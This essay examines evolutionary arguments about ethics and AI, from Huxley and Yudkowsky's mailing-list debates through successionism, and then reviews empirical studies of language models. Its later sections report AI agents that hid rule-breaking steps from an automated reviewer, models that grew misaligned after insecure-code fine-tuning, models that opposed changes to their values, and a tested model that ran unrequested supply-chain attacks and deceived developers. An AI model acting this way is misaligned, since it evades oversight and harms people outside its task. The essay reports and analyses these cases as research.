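Huxley went further and claimed that moral progress depends on *combating* what he called the cosmic process, which included the struggle for existence. This doesn't follow from his point about origins. Selection favoured parental love, and that gives us no reason to fight it. The American philosopher John Dewey replied to him in 1898, in an article also called *Evolution and Ethics*. Dewey noticed that some of Huxley's expressions didn't fit this sharp opposition. He argued that the environment people have to suit now includes other people, with their laws and expectations. A man who would have done well as a raider in one century may be imprisoned for the same behaviour in the next. Bostrom made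 a similar point when he denied that his taxes and subsidies would help "the weak and unfit", since the way we set up society partly decides who is fit.

Dewey's reply shows that ethics and selection can favor the same behavior. It doesn't give selection any moral authority, because a society can also reward cruelty. For example, slaveholders are well suited to an environment where the law protects slavery.

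Some philosophers think that an evolutionary origin makes our moral beliefs *less* trustworthy. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill because it shaped our values by favoring those that helped reproduction, whether or not they were true.

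Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. Some critics say the arguments would also discredit far too many of our other beliefs. They also have less force against views on which moral truths depend on our attitudes, since evolution can't have led us away from a truth our attitudes help to create. But if the arguments do discredit all our values, they can't help anyone who wants to follow evolution, because they also discredit the belief that we should follow it.

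The argument that all our values are unreliable would be just as awkward for Yudkowsky's hope of building an AI to find the right answer for us. Dale and Saad point out that making an AI follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, doesn't avoid the problem, because the belief that this is the right target is itself a moral judgement and so is also discredited by the argument.

### Hall's case for evolved morality

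Hall's version of evolutionary ethics is more attractive than any of these arguments, because he treated morality as knowledge. He first set it out around 2000 in the essay *Ethics for Machines*, and developed it in *Beyond AI*. He argued that people can't foresee all the long-term effects of lying or stealing, so they follow rules that sum up what their ancestors learned from their mistakes. Hall wrote that ethics and science are "in a surprisingly strong sense" the same thing, since both collect the wisdom of many people over many generations.

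Hall's main evidence was history. Forty thousand years ago, people lived in tribes of a few hundred and were almost constantly at war. Our genes have hardly changed since then, but we can now live in peace in societies that span a continent. He concluded that our ideas must have improved, and that we have become better mostly because we have become smarter.

If so, Hall thought, machines might continue the improvement. AIs could copy experience from one another, so a new one would begin with memories from long before it was created. They could start out kind and learn selfishness only if they needed it, whereas he thought human babies are born prepared for the worst conditions. They would not need sexual jealousy or the deference to authority that lets ordinary people commit atrocities under orders. An AI that expected to live for ever would also have to expect that somebody would eventually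 find out what it had done. Hall also relied on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments showed that cooperative programs can prosper among other cooperative programs.

Spencer had a similar theory. He believed that lessons about what was useful built up over generations and were inherited as moral intuitions. Children don't biologically inherit what their parents learn, but software could inherit what earlier versions learned, so this part of Spencer's theory is more plausible for AIs than for people.

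It is hard to say what the accumulated lessons are about, and if they are about how groups survive and grow, some of them are horrible. Our ancestors also learned how to raid their neighbours, and Hall noted that slavery was a stable form of social organisation for many centuries. He rightly left such lessons out of what he wanted machines to inherit. But he had to judge them by a standard of honesty, peace and concern for others, which he could not get from success in the struggle for existence.

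So Hall doesn't bridge the is-ought gap, though he may not need to. Medicine assumes that people want to be healthy, rather than deriving the value of health from biology, and uses biology to help them. A science of ethics could likewise assume that peace and honesty are good and study how to get more of both. On this reading, Hall's theory is a good account of how a machine that already cared about peace and honesty could become much better at them than we are.

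This argument is less reassuring about a machine that doesn't care. The lesson that cooperation is advantageous comes from dealings between rough equals, and Hall admitted that AIs might differ so much in ability that the pressure to return favours would disappear. He also expected corporate AIs to be aggressive and selfish, and military ones to have different but equally disturbing motives. Even in his optimistic future, he wrote, machines that became much more honest and caring than humans might refuse to deal with us, "and we would deserve it".

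### Human values as a fact about human biology

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a recent proposal on the forum LessWrong, uses evolution more modestly, to define human values for AIs that already want to serve them. Yudkowsky defined those values as what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. The proposal instead defines them as the preferences that evolution gave us, including the sense of fairness and other compromises that let us live in groups. Evolutionary psychologists, with much help from AIs, would then work out what those preferences are.

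The proposal isn't meant to settle every question. Evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering: they rank some outcomes and leave others unranked. Suppose that nearly everyone prefers a free society (A) and an orderly one (B) to human extinction (C), but people disagree about A and B. An AI could score A, B and C as 3, 2 and 1, or as 2, 3 and 1, and still fit human values, but not as 1, 2 and 3, because that ranks extinction highest. The hope is that the intuitions we share are enough to rule out the worst outcomes.

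The proposal says that it "ducks" Hume's problem by keeping to facts about what humans tend to judge. This works as a definition, since "humans evolved to dislike unfairness" is a factual claim that researchers can test. But the proposal also advises us not to care about the welfare of AIs for their own sake, and describes this as practical advice with no moral content. It argues that such care is maladaptive because AIs are tools that we can build to want what we want, as a beaver's dam serves the beaver.

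One commenter replied that arguments about who deserves moral concern are moral arguments, whatever their author calls them, and that a sentient being's suffering matters, "full stop". The commenter was right that calling a behaviour maladaptive doesn't settle whether to avoid it. Using contraception and not donating to sperm banks are both maladaptive in the strict sense. The proposal's better reason for its advice is that giving rights to powerful AIs might lead to human extinction. That should influence anyone who wants humanity to survive, but because of that desire rather than any fact about evolution.

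The same thing happens when our evolved preferences conflict with each other or with modern life. Another commenter warned that reading values out of evolutionary psychology would favour tribalism, since our ancestors mostly cared about their own group. The reply was that in a world with nuclear weapons, people should reflect and count the whole species as their tribe. We also evolved to love sugar, which now gives many of us diabetes, so an AI would have to choose between respecting the craving and respecting the wish to be healthy. By the proposal's own account, evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle this choice, and the proposal falls back on something close to Yudkowsky's extrapolation.

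Evolutionary psychology might still be a good way to find out what humans care about, which an AI would need to know to help us. But someone would first have to give the AI the goal of helping.

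## How arguments about evolution can excuse harm to people

Claims about evolution and ethics can be wrong without hurting anybody. They become dangerous when people combine them into a permission, which usually takes three steps:

1. Some beings are more advanced than others, and the more advanced ones matter more.
2. If one kind of being displaces another, it must have been the more advanced.
3. The displacement will happen whatever anyone does, so nobody is responsible for those it harms.

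People who make this argument can use each step to deflect criticism of another. When asked why the winners matter more, they can reply that the winners won, and when asked whether the winners should have won, they can reply that nobody could have stopped them. A person who ranks machines above humans because machines are cleverer can also use that standard to rank some humans above others.

### Moravec and the failed reptiles

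In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec what his robots would do to society and the economy. Moravec's answer, quoted in *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), was that the question was largely irrelevant, because people are "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and what matters in the long run is "what's left over". He asked whether it matters to us now that the dinosaurs are extinct. When Dery said he wouldn't compare failed reptiles to people at the bottom of the socioeconomic ladder, Moravec replied, "But I would."

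This argument contains all three steps: a rocket drops the parts it no longer needs, only what is left over counts, and it "doesn't matter what people do".

The question about dinosaurs is a weaker argument than it sounds. Their extinction doesn't matter much to us, but neither does the death of a particular Roman slave, which mattered a great deal to him. If harm stopped counting once nobody was left to mind it, killing a whole group would be less wrong than killing part of it.

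The comparison with poor people is also bad biology. A line of reptiles fails in evolutionary terms when it leaves no descendants. Poor people have children, and in many times and places they have had more than the rich. Moravec needed a different standard to call them failures, such as wealth, and that standard doesn't come from natural selection.

Goertzel wrote his account seven years after the interview and included only an extract. He thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. The harshest line, that some human cultures are "worse failures than others", is Goertzel's summary, not a quotation. The exchange is good evidence that Moravec would defend the comparison when pressed, but weak evidence that he wanted anyone to treat the poor badly.

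### Goertzel's warning

Goertzel shared the Extropians' anger at laws against experimenting on one's own mind and body, and agreed that humans are not the final product of cosmic evolution. But he objected to their combining future technology with "simplistic, uncompassionate libertarian philosophy". He argued that people who notice how much moral codes vary are tempted to ignore human values altogether and concentrate on knowledge and power, which seem more absolute. They can then easily look down on anyone who can't take the next evolutionary step.

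Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, an Extropian who had fled the Soviet Union, told him, only half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay it should suffocate. In person Chislenko was kind and gave his ideas away for free. Goertzel saw the same contrast in Nietzsche, and it didn't reassure him, because Nietzsche's work later played a role in atrocities. He imagined cyborg despots selling air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and citing Extropian writings to argue that humans were going to become obsolete anyway.

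An Extropian could fairly answer that despots can misuse anything. More had also written that his ideal person would not be a plunderer and would "exude benevolence". Goertzel replied that the benevolence seemed "oddly understated". Libertarians claim that the wealth created by free markets eventually reaches the poor. Goertzel considered this plausible but wrong, and the Extropians paid so little attention to how it would happen that he wondered whether they took it seriously. When he suggested on their mailing list that compassion might be an ethical universal, he got little besides a few insults and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand. That was one person's experience during a 30-day free trial. His complaint about the missing explanation doesn't depend on it, because anyone who predicts that most people will be left behind should address what those who get ahead owe them.

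### Social Darwinism and eugenics

Goertzel called the Extropian vision "Social-Darwinist". People use the term for attempts to justify inequality, conquest or neglect of the weak by appeal to struggle and selection. Hardly anyone called himself a social Darwinist, and historians disagree about how much of a movement there was. In a 1944 history that made the term famous, Richard Hofstadter argued that American defenders of unrestrained business had drawn heavily on Darwin and Spencer. Robert Bannister replied in 1979 that they had rarely done so, and that critics of laissez-faire had largely created the image of a social Darwinist movement.

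Eugenics did more obvious harm. Darwin's half-cousin Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for the project of improving humanity through breeding. American states later sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. The historian Thomas Leonard stresses that many American eugenicists were progressive reformers who wanted experts and governments to manage society, which is nearly the opposite of standing back and letting the fittest win.

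Historians also dispute how much Darwin's ideas contributed to Nazism. Richard Weikart argues that Darwinism weakened the belief that every human life is sacred and so helped prepare the way for Nazi crimes. Robert Richards answers that Hitler was not a Darwinian and took his racial ideas from elsewhere.

Eugenicists often complained that the "unfit" were having too many children. But in Darwin's sense, people with more surviving children *are* fitter. Eugenicists therefore accepted that some people rank above others but rejected the idea that reproductive success shows who they are. They must have got their ranking from somewhere else, such as prejudice about class, race or disability. This supports the historians who think that evolution gave eugenicists their vocabulary more than their motive. The vocabulary still mattered, because a judge who would hesitate to sterilise a woman for being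 poor may agree to it if experts tell him that it is scientifically necessary.

### Den Otter's race

Den Otter didn't think replacing humanity would be good. Moravec's hope that the robots would remember us as their parents gave him no comfort, because he wanted to experience the future himself. He used evolution to predict how a superintelligence would behave, and then to decide what he could do about it.

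In a message that Yudkowsky answered on 28 July 1999, den Otter argued that altruism, bonding and honour evolved because "tribal monkey-men" were too weak to survive alone. A superintelligence, in den Otter's view, would need nobody and would shed these habits, if it ever had them. It would see humans as microbes that might produce a competitor and so reduce its control. Den Otter concluded that nobody should build a conscious AI until people had made themselves superhuman by uploading their minds.

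Yudkowsky described this as a wish to be first. Den Otter corrected him, saying he wanted to be *among* the first, in a group of 600 or 6,000 who would all upload at the same moment, with security to stop anyone from getting ahead. He said he wasn't excluding anyone, because people excluded themselves through indifference or defeatism. But he also thought that more than 99.99% of the world's population "lacks vision", so by his reasoning nearly everyone would be left behind and would be to blame for it.

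The plan also needed people to experiment on. Den Otter proposed to begin with animals and go on to humans, "preferably people who don't grasp the full potential of being uploaded". He later said the procedure could be reversible and that keen video gamers would volunteer. He also planned to test copies and then delete them, and Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind. On 5 August, den Otter suggested altering them so that they lacked free will, or merging with them afterwards so that nobody died. He added that a copy couldn't do much if it disagreed, since the original would be faster and in control. When Yudkowsky said he would do nothing to oppose nanotechnology, although he expected it to blow up the world, den Otter answered that the race was "way too important to worry about good sportsmanship".

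Den Otter thought the kinder uploads would protect ordinary people and the others would compromise to avoid a lethal fight. Both he and Yudkowsky estimated the odds without any data. Den Otter put everyone's chance of survival above 10%, and that of the participants as high as 50%. Yudkowsky gave den Otter at most a 1% chance of being one of the first six uploads and AIs at least a 10% chance of being benevolent, and concluded that working on AI was ten times better.

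A better objection, from Yudkowsky, was that den Otter's prediction applies equally to uploaded humans. If great power makes a mind shed its altruism, den Otter will lose his too and see the people he left behind as microbes. Those people therefore have the same reason to stop him as he has to stop the AI. Like den Otter, More preferred improving humans to building independent superintelligences, but he rejected den Otter's premise. He thought that even ultraintelligent beings should gain from cooperation and exchange, and he didn't want total control even for himself.

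### The rule of shared fate

Most of this broke the rule against a private Singularity in Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles*, which says a Singularitarian must be willing to share whatever fate she expects for most of humanity. She may be "in it for the godhood" if she thinks godhood is open to everyone else. She may believe the first group to build an AI will control the universe, but then she must be content for another Singularitarian to build it.

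Yudkowsky insisted that the rule concerned the meaning of a word and had nothing to do with altruism. He compared it to the word "libertarian", which means someone who wants liberty for everyone. Someone who wants liberty only for himself might just as well support a dictatorship in which he is the dictator.

He also had a practical reason for making the rule part of the definition. He thought it quite likely that people would hijack the movement for a Singularity that saved only some, perhaps chosen for their convictions or intelligence. He described the result as "being correctly called Nazis". He was worried about more than bad publicity, because he thought the accusation would be true.

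The rule removes much of the temptation in the three steps, since people who rank others usually put themselves near the top. But it forbids people only from making exceptions of themselves, so it still allows a Singularity that kills everyone, which Yudkowsky called a "Shiva-Singularity" after the Hindu god associated with destruction. A pilot who deliberately crashes a full aeroplane dies too, but that doesn't make the crash any better for his passengers, who had no say in it. Bryan Moss had already joked about this kind of loophole in a reply to Yudkowsky in March 1999. He described himself as an "ultra egoist" who might decide that a whim to destroy humanity amounted to justifiable suicide.

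### Attachments as leftovers of evolution

People can also reach extermination from the opposite direction, by denying that evolution has any moral authority:

1. Evolution gave us our attachment to ourselves, our families and our species because it helped genes to spread.
2. A motive with that origin has no authority over what is right.
3. So these attachments shouldn't count against replacing humanity.

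Yudkowsky came close to excusing harm in this way in his argument with den Otter. Den Otter had written that reason dictates survival, because pleasure is better than death, and that if "symmetry" told him to kill himself it could "kiss my ass". On 1 August 1999 Yudkowsky accused him of putting his "evolved, hormonal, emotional impulses" above logic. In the same message he estimated that humanity had lived five trillion person-years so far (50,000 years at an average population of 100 million). Another decade for the six billion people then alive would add 60 billion, or about 1%, which he called "a minor fluctuation". Den Otter answered that a decade matters to the person who gets it.

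By early December 1998, Yudkowsky had written that he was "willing to accept that extermination may be the ethically correct thing to do", meaning the extermination of humanity. In March 1999 he considered a future in which superintelligences spare humans only because killing them would frighten other species away from their own Singularities. Even if this affected only one species in a septillion (10²⁴), he thought it would be logical to use an octillionth (10⁻²⁷) of available resources to run humans, since the gain would be about a thousand times the resources used. In that case, he wrote, he would kill himself to free up his own share, unless even this might scare somebody off.

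These statements don't show that Yudkowsky wanted humanity to die or planned to bring it about. He said in 1998 that he had never proposed to exterminate anyone, and that he would be happy enough if people could grow slowly into superintelligences. He wanted to leave such decisions to superintelligence because humans have a dismal record of deciding that the end justifies the means. In March 1999 he also worried that a person might falsely believe himself superintelligent and therefore entitled to wipe out humanity. In another message of 1 August, he wrote that he would move against Moravec if Moravec actually advocated human extinction or tried to program it into the first AIs, and that he would equally move against anyone who advocated human survival at all costs.

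The posts only partly support the idea that dismissing evolved attachments *led* him to this view. He gave more weight to two other reasons. He thought that superintelligences would know what matters and that he knew nothing about it, so he deferred to them. He also wanted to assume as little as possible, and said he no longer cared about his own survival or humanity's because neither belonged to the smallest set of assumptions he needed to choose between actions. The argument about evolution mostly helped him dismiss objections. He could treat billions of people's desire to live as an evolved impulse rather than a reason not to kill them.

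Den Otter used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He dismissed altruism as a leftover from tribal life, while Yudkowsky called altruism "the default state of intelligence" and dismissed selfishness as an emotion produced by the brain's limbic system. Den Otter then pointed out that logic also developed as an aid to survival, and that Yudkowsky's emotions made him worship it. He was right that the argument can't be applied selectively. Curiosity and the love of truth also evolved, so people who dismiss only some motives as leftovers have another reason for choosing those motives.

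The third step contains another mistake. Our attachments influence our judgements about what is valuable, and an evolutionary explanation might make us trust those judgements less. But our attachments are also part of what we lose when somebody kills us or the people we love. A father who learns why selection favoured parental love still loses his daughter if she dies, and the explanation doesn't reduce the harm to either of them.

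Den Otter also identified a weakness in Yudkowsky's deference. He wrote that a superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth and discover "five minutes" later that it had been wrong. He also asked how Yudkowsky could be sure of his current views when he had changed them radically before. In August 2000, den Otter jokingly proposed a T-shirt with a skull and the slogan "NO FLESH SHALL BE SPARED". He explained that the slogan could mean either extinction or uploading, with an agreed probability of 50% each.

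### Successionism

Goertzel took comfort in the Extropians being a fringe group, because that made them unlikely to gain the power to impose their ideas. Since then, the idea that AI should replace us has gained supporters closer to the people who build AI. These supporters are now called successionists, and they believe it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to replace humanity.

The most eminent of them is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. His reasons were roughly that nobody governs the whole world and humanity has no agreed view about how to run it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that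 the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He also said that we can choose whether to regard the successors as our offspring and be proud of them.

Even if each premise is true, the conclusion covers very different futures, in which beings more powerful than us might keep us, ignore us or kill us. People can be proud of their children without wanting to die when the children grow up. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* replies to "extinctionists" who call the end of humanity either an evolutionary imperative or unavoidable because somebody else will bring it about if we don't. The essay calls these arguments thin and adds that helping to cause our own extinction makes little sense even in evolutionary terms. That is correct, because selection doesn't favour creatures that give up their descendants' place to something that carries none of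 their genes.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks that people who build advanced AI should aim for a mind that we would happily put in charge of life's future in our place. He organised the best-known gathering on this idea, the "Worthy Successor" symposium, which brought AI researchers and philosophers to a $30 million mansion. Not everyone agreed with him. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling a Worthy Successor audience that AI could be just a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson brave for entering the room.

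Nobody has good figures on how common this view is, but some critics have the impression that it is widespread. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* calls replacement by separate AIs "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, and cites the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people. Public statements can also mislead. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). But he was describing what could happen if humans did not successfully merge with machines, and he has since said that OpenAI wants to build tools and "not entities to replace" people.

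"Digital eugenics" is a fair name for successionism to the extent that its supporters rank lives by intelligence. Faggella wrote on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. The name fits less well when supporters expect to disappear too, because eugenicists rarely proposed their own sterilisation. The Nation's question about who will get to merge with AI, and who will own the computers, is closer to the old problem of eugenics. A merger open only to those who can pay would leave most people in the same position as den Otter's plan would.

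### Reasons for a successor that don't rest on evolution

Some people would accept AIs replacing humans if the AIs had the right qualities. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* argues that AIs might not be conscious, since human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and current AIs have nothing like them. It considers successors more acceptable if they are clearly separate individuals and if they continue art, philosophy and curiosity. It notes that only some of these pursuits would arise by themselves. For example, a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would still study physics, because that would help it make them, but it might have no use for music. On this view, replacing us would be worthwhile only if the successors had what makes human life worth living, and nobody can currently check whether a machine is conscious.

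Others care about the total amount of value. One estimate is that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could ever live. If every life counts equally, then raising the chance of such a future by one part in 10⁴⁸ is worth as much as 10¹⁰ lives, more than everyone alive today. This argument doesn't appeal to evolution, but it can excuse at least as much harm. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects the conclusion and prefers that our actual descendants spread among the planets, even if that is slower and produces less total value. It agrees that if extinction were almost certain, it would be worth trying to leave a good successor, but this would no more give anyone a reason to die than making a will does.

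Critics have argued that if he approves of apes having evolved into humans, he should also approve of a much faster version of the same process. One answer is that approving of a result doesn't mean approving of every way to get it. Many of us exist because of wars that brought our grandparents together, and we can be glad to be alive without wanting another war.

People can also value designed life without trying to maximise anything. *Alignment and succession* imagines a forest where trees grow handholds and walkways for climbers, glowing mushrooms light the paths, no insects bite and bears never attack. Its author would love such a forest but wouldn't want it to replace all the others. Someone could likewise welcome artificial minds as an addition to the world. This is the most attractive reason for creating them, but it is also a reason to keep humans, which Bostrom's moral insurance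 argument supports too.

Philosophers who study extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way. They would see nothing wrong with it if everyone freely decided to have no children. Others think an empty future would be a further loss, perhaps an enormous one. A third group thinks it would be better if there were no humans at all, but nearly all of them condemn killing people to bring this about. A worthy successor might make up for the empty future that concerns the second group, but it would not help the people who die early. Successionists still have to explain why those deaths would be acceptable, when all three groups mostly object to them.

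Successionists who want to avoid excusing harm have to say how humans will disappear and whether people will have agreed to it. Their argument would excuse harm if a machine killed everyone, however wise the machine was, but not if people chose over several generations to have no children.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the view's appeal differently. It argues that people helping to build something they fear feel an uncomfortable conflict, and that ideas which devalue humanity relieve it. If humans are only cruel and irrational apes, their replacement looks less tragic. This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because a comforting belief can still be correct, just as an evolved attachment can still matter.

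Some people who don't want humanity replaced also accept the third step, inevitability. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, discusses plans to let AIs take charge, and says that most AI companies know this is not a good solution but have nothing better. Some researchers reject the idea outright. Boaz Barak thinks that humans should keep control, with well-behaved AIs helping to hold the others in check. But Ruxandra Teslo, whom thezvi quotes, told a reporter that some of the people who create AI want an external force to stop them because they feel that they can't stop on their own. People who hope for this believe that somebody could stop them, so they can't also excuse their work by saying that the outcome was inevitable. They could ask for a law to stop them, or refuse to do the part of the work that frightens them.

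## What tests of AI systems show about capability and kindness

The people on the mailing lists had no advanced AI systems to examine. Researchers now have large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Developers then train them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. These models aren't superintelligences, but they vary widely in ability, so researchers can check whether more capable models behave better.

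In 1998 Bostrom distinguished recognising what is good from being moved by it. Tests of AI also have to measure whether a model can do harm, because a weak model may be harmless only through incompetence.

### Knowing what people judge right

The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group or another. Millions of people have answered them online. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put the dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models. The smallest had 0.27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest 1,000 billion. He measured the distance *D* between each model's preferences and people's, and found that it shrank as the model's size *S* grew:

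*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to human preferences, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to human preferences, especially among the smaller models.

This is some evidence that more capable AI systems know better what people consider right. But average opinion can differ from moral truth, as Yudkowsky's example of Americans in 1800 shows.

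Even the match with average opinion is imperfect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that where people are divided, models tend to show exaggerated preferences and choose the same option almost every time. If 60% of people would spare a younger person over an older one, a model that always does so matches the majority but doesn't reflect the other 40%. The survey adds that models' answers change with the language of the question.

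*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested whether models that process both images and text kept their moral stance when a user denied that it was right. In three families of models, the larger ones were often more likely to give way. A larger model may be better at working out both what most people think is right and what the user wants to hear.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined how 13 models explain their moral choices, using a scale of stages that psychologists developed for people. Most adults reason at Stage 4. The models' stages varied very little with size, although larger models would be expected to reach higher stages if moral reasoning developed with size. One possible explanation is that even small models have learned what high-minded moral reasoning sounds like. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found gaps between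 the abstract principles models state and their judgements about particular cases.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

Petersen hoped that coherence would lead a superintelligence towards ethics. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, tested whether models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

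They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a statistical model to the answers. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ(x)* and a variance *σ²(x)*, and the probability that the AI prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( [*μ(x)* − *μ(y)*] / √[*σ²(x)* + *σ²(y)*] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the AI chooses *x* about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well across many pairs, the preferences are coherent.

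The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

More capable models also had more similar preferences, which looks like a small version of moral convergence, but their preferences weren't always admirable. By the paper's estimate, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, more capable models were generally more averse to outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, though some capable models were exceptions. More capable models were also more opposed to having their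 values changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity would predict, but the paper found no evidence that current models actively resist such changes.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences converge because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the models have found moral truth, just as two students who read the same textbook may give the same wrong answer.

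The method has weaknesses. The models couldn't answer that two outcomes were equally good, so a slight habit of choosing one word over another could look like a moral preference. Averaging over both orders of the options corrects for a habit of answering "A", but it also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent. Some of the apparent growth in firm preferences might therefore come from larger models being better at answering the question.

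The exchange rates need particular care. For each country, the paper fits a curve of the form *U(N)* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. The number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is then

*N* = *e*^[(*b*(Japan) − *b*(US)) / *a*(US)].

Using invented values, if the two *b*s differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is about 10 lives when *a* is 1, but about 100 when *a* is 0.5. Small errors in the fitted curve can therefore produce large errors in the exchange rate. If you ask a model that gives these answers directly whether it prefers one country's people, its answer may be no. We can't tell from either answer what the model would do if it were allocating medicine.

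The 23 models also came from different developers who trained them in different ways, so the comparison can't separate the effects of capability from those of training. The same paper showed that training can change these preferences. When the researchers trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations it wasn't trained on.

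### Changing conduct while ability stays about the same

Changing a model's conduct without making it much more or less capable would support the orthogonality thesis. Researchers can come close to this with fine-tuning, which gives an already trained model a little extra training.

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice, in response to questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a small set of selected questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The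 model seemed to have learned something about the kind of assistant that secretly writes insecure code.

Several thousand pieces of code can't have taught the model much about ethics or the world that it didn't already know. It gave very different answers with nearly the same knowledge, so knowing what people consider right wasn't enough to make it behave well. Fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, though, so this isn't a perfect test of the orthogonality thesis.

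The result also complicates the idea that a mind's goals are separate from the rest of it. The researchers trained one bad habit and got several others. This doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, but in these systems some combinations of ability and goals seem much easier to produce than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted where it would appear. They also varied the learning schedule but found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

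Misbehaviour can also spread when models learn reward hacking, the danger in Hibbard's plan. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents, a way of giving a model new beliefs, did not protect against this spread.

Training in the other direction gives better evidence about constant ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct bad behavior in other models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The study covered ten failures, including deception, seeking power and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model in runs of about 30 minutes, and checked how the scores changed.

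The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(*new score* − *original score*) / (*perfect score* − *original score*).

For example, if a model was honest in 60% of cases and training raised this to 80%, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues also tested the model's general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if it made the model clearly worse at any of these.

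For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. So people, or agents working for them, can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power while leaving its general ability about the same. However, a method could pass with a small loss of ability, and three tests don't cover everything a model can do.

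The agents weren't always honest themselves. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their runs and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. In some, the agent hid a rule-breaking step, such as using test data, so that an automated reviewer would approve its method. To hide the step, it almost certainly needed some grasp of what the reviewer would reject. The study also chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, so it gives much less reason for confidence about failures nobody has thought to test.

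### Greater skill and the rate of harm

In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. AISI ran the test in a simulation before the model's public release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Without being asked, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks against targets outside the scope of its task. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

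According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

It would be easy to conclude that the more capable model was more malicious, but greater skill alone could raise the rate. A model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds, so

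*completed attacks* = *share of runs with an attempt* × *share of attempts that succeed*.

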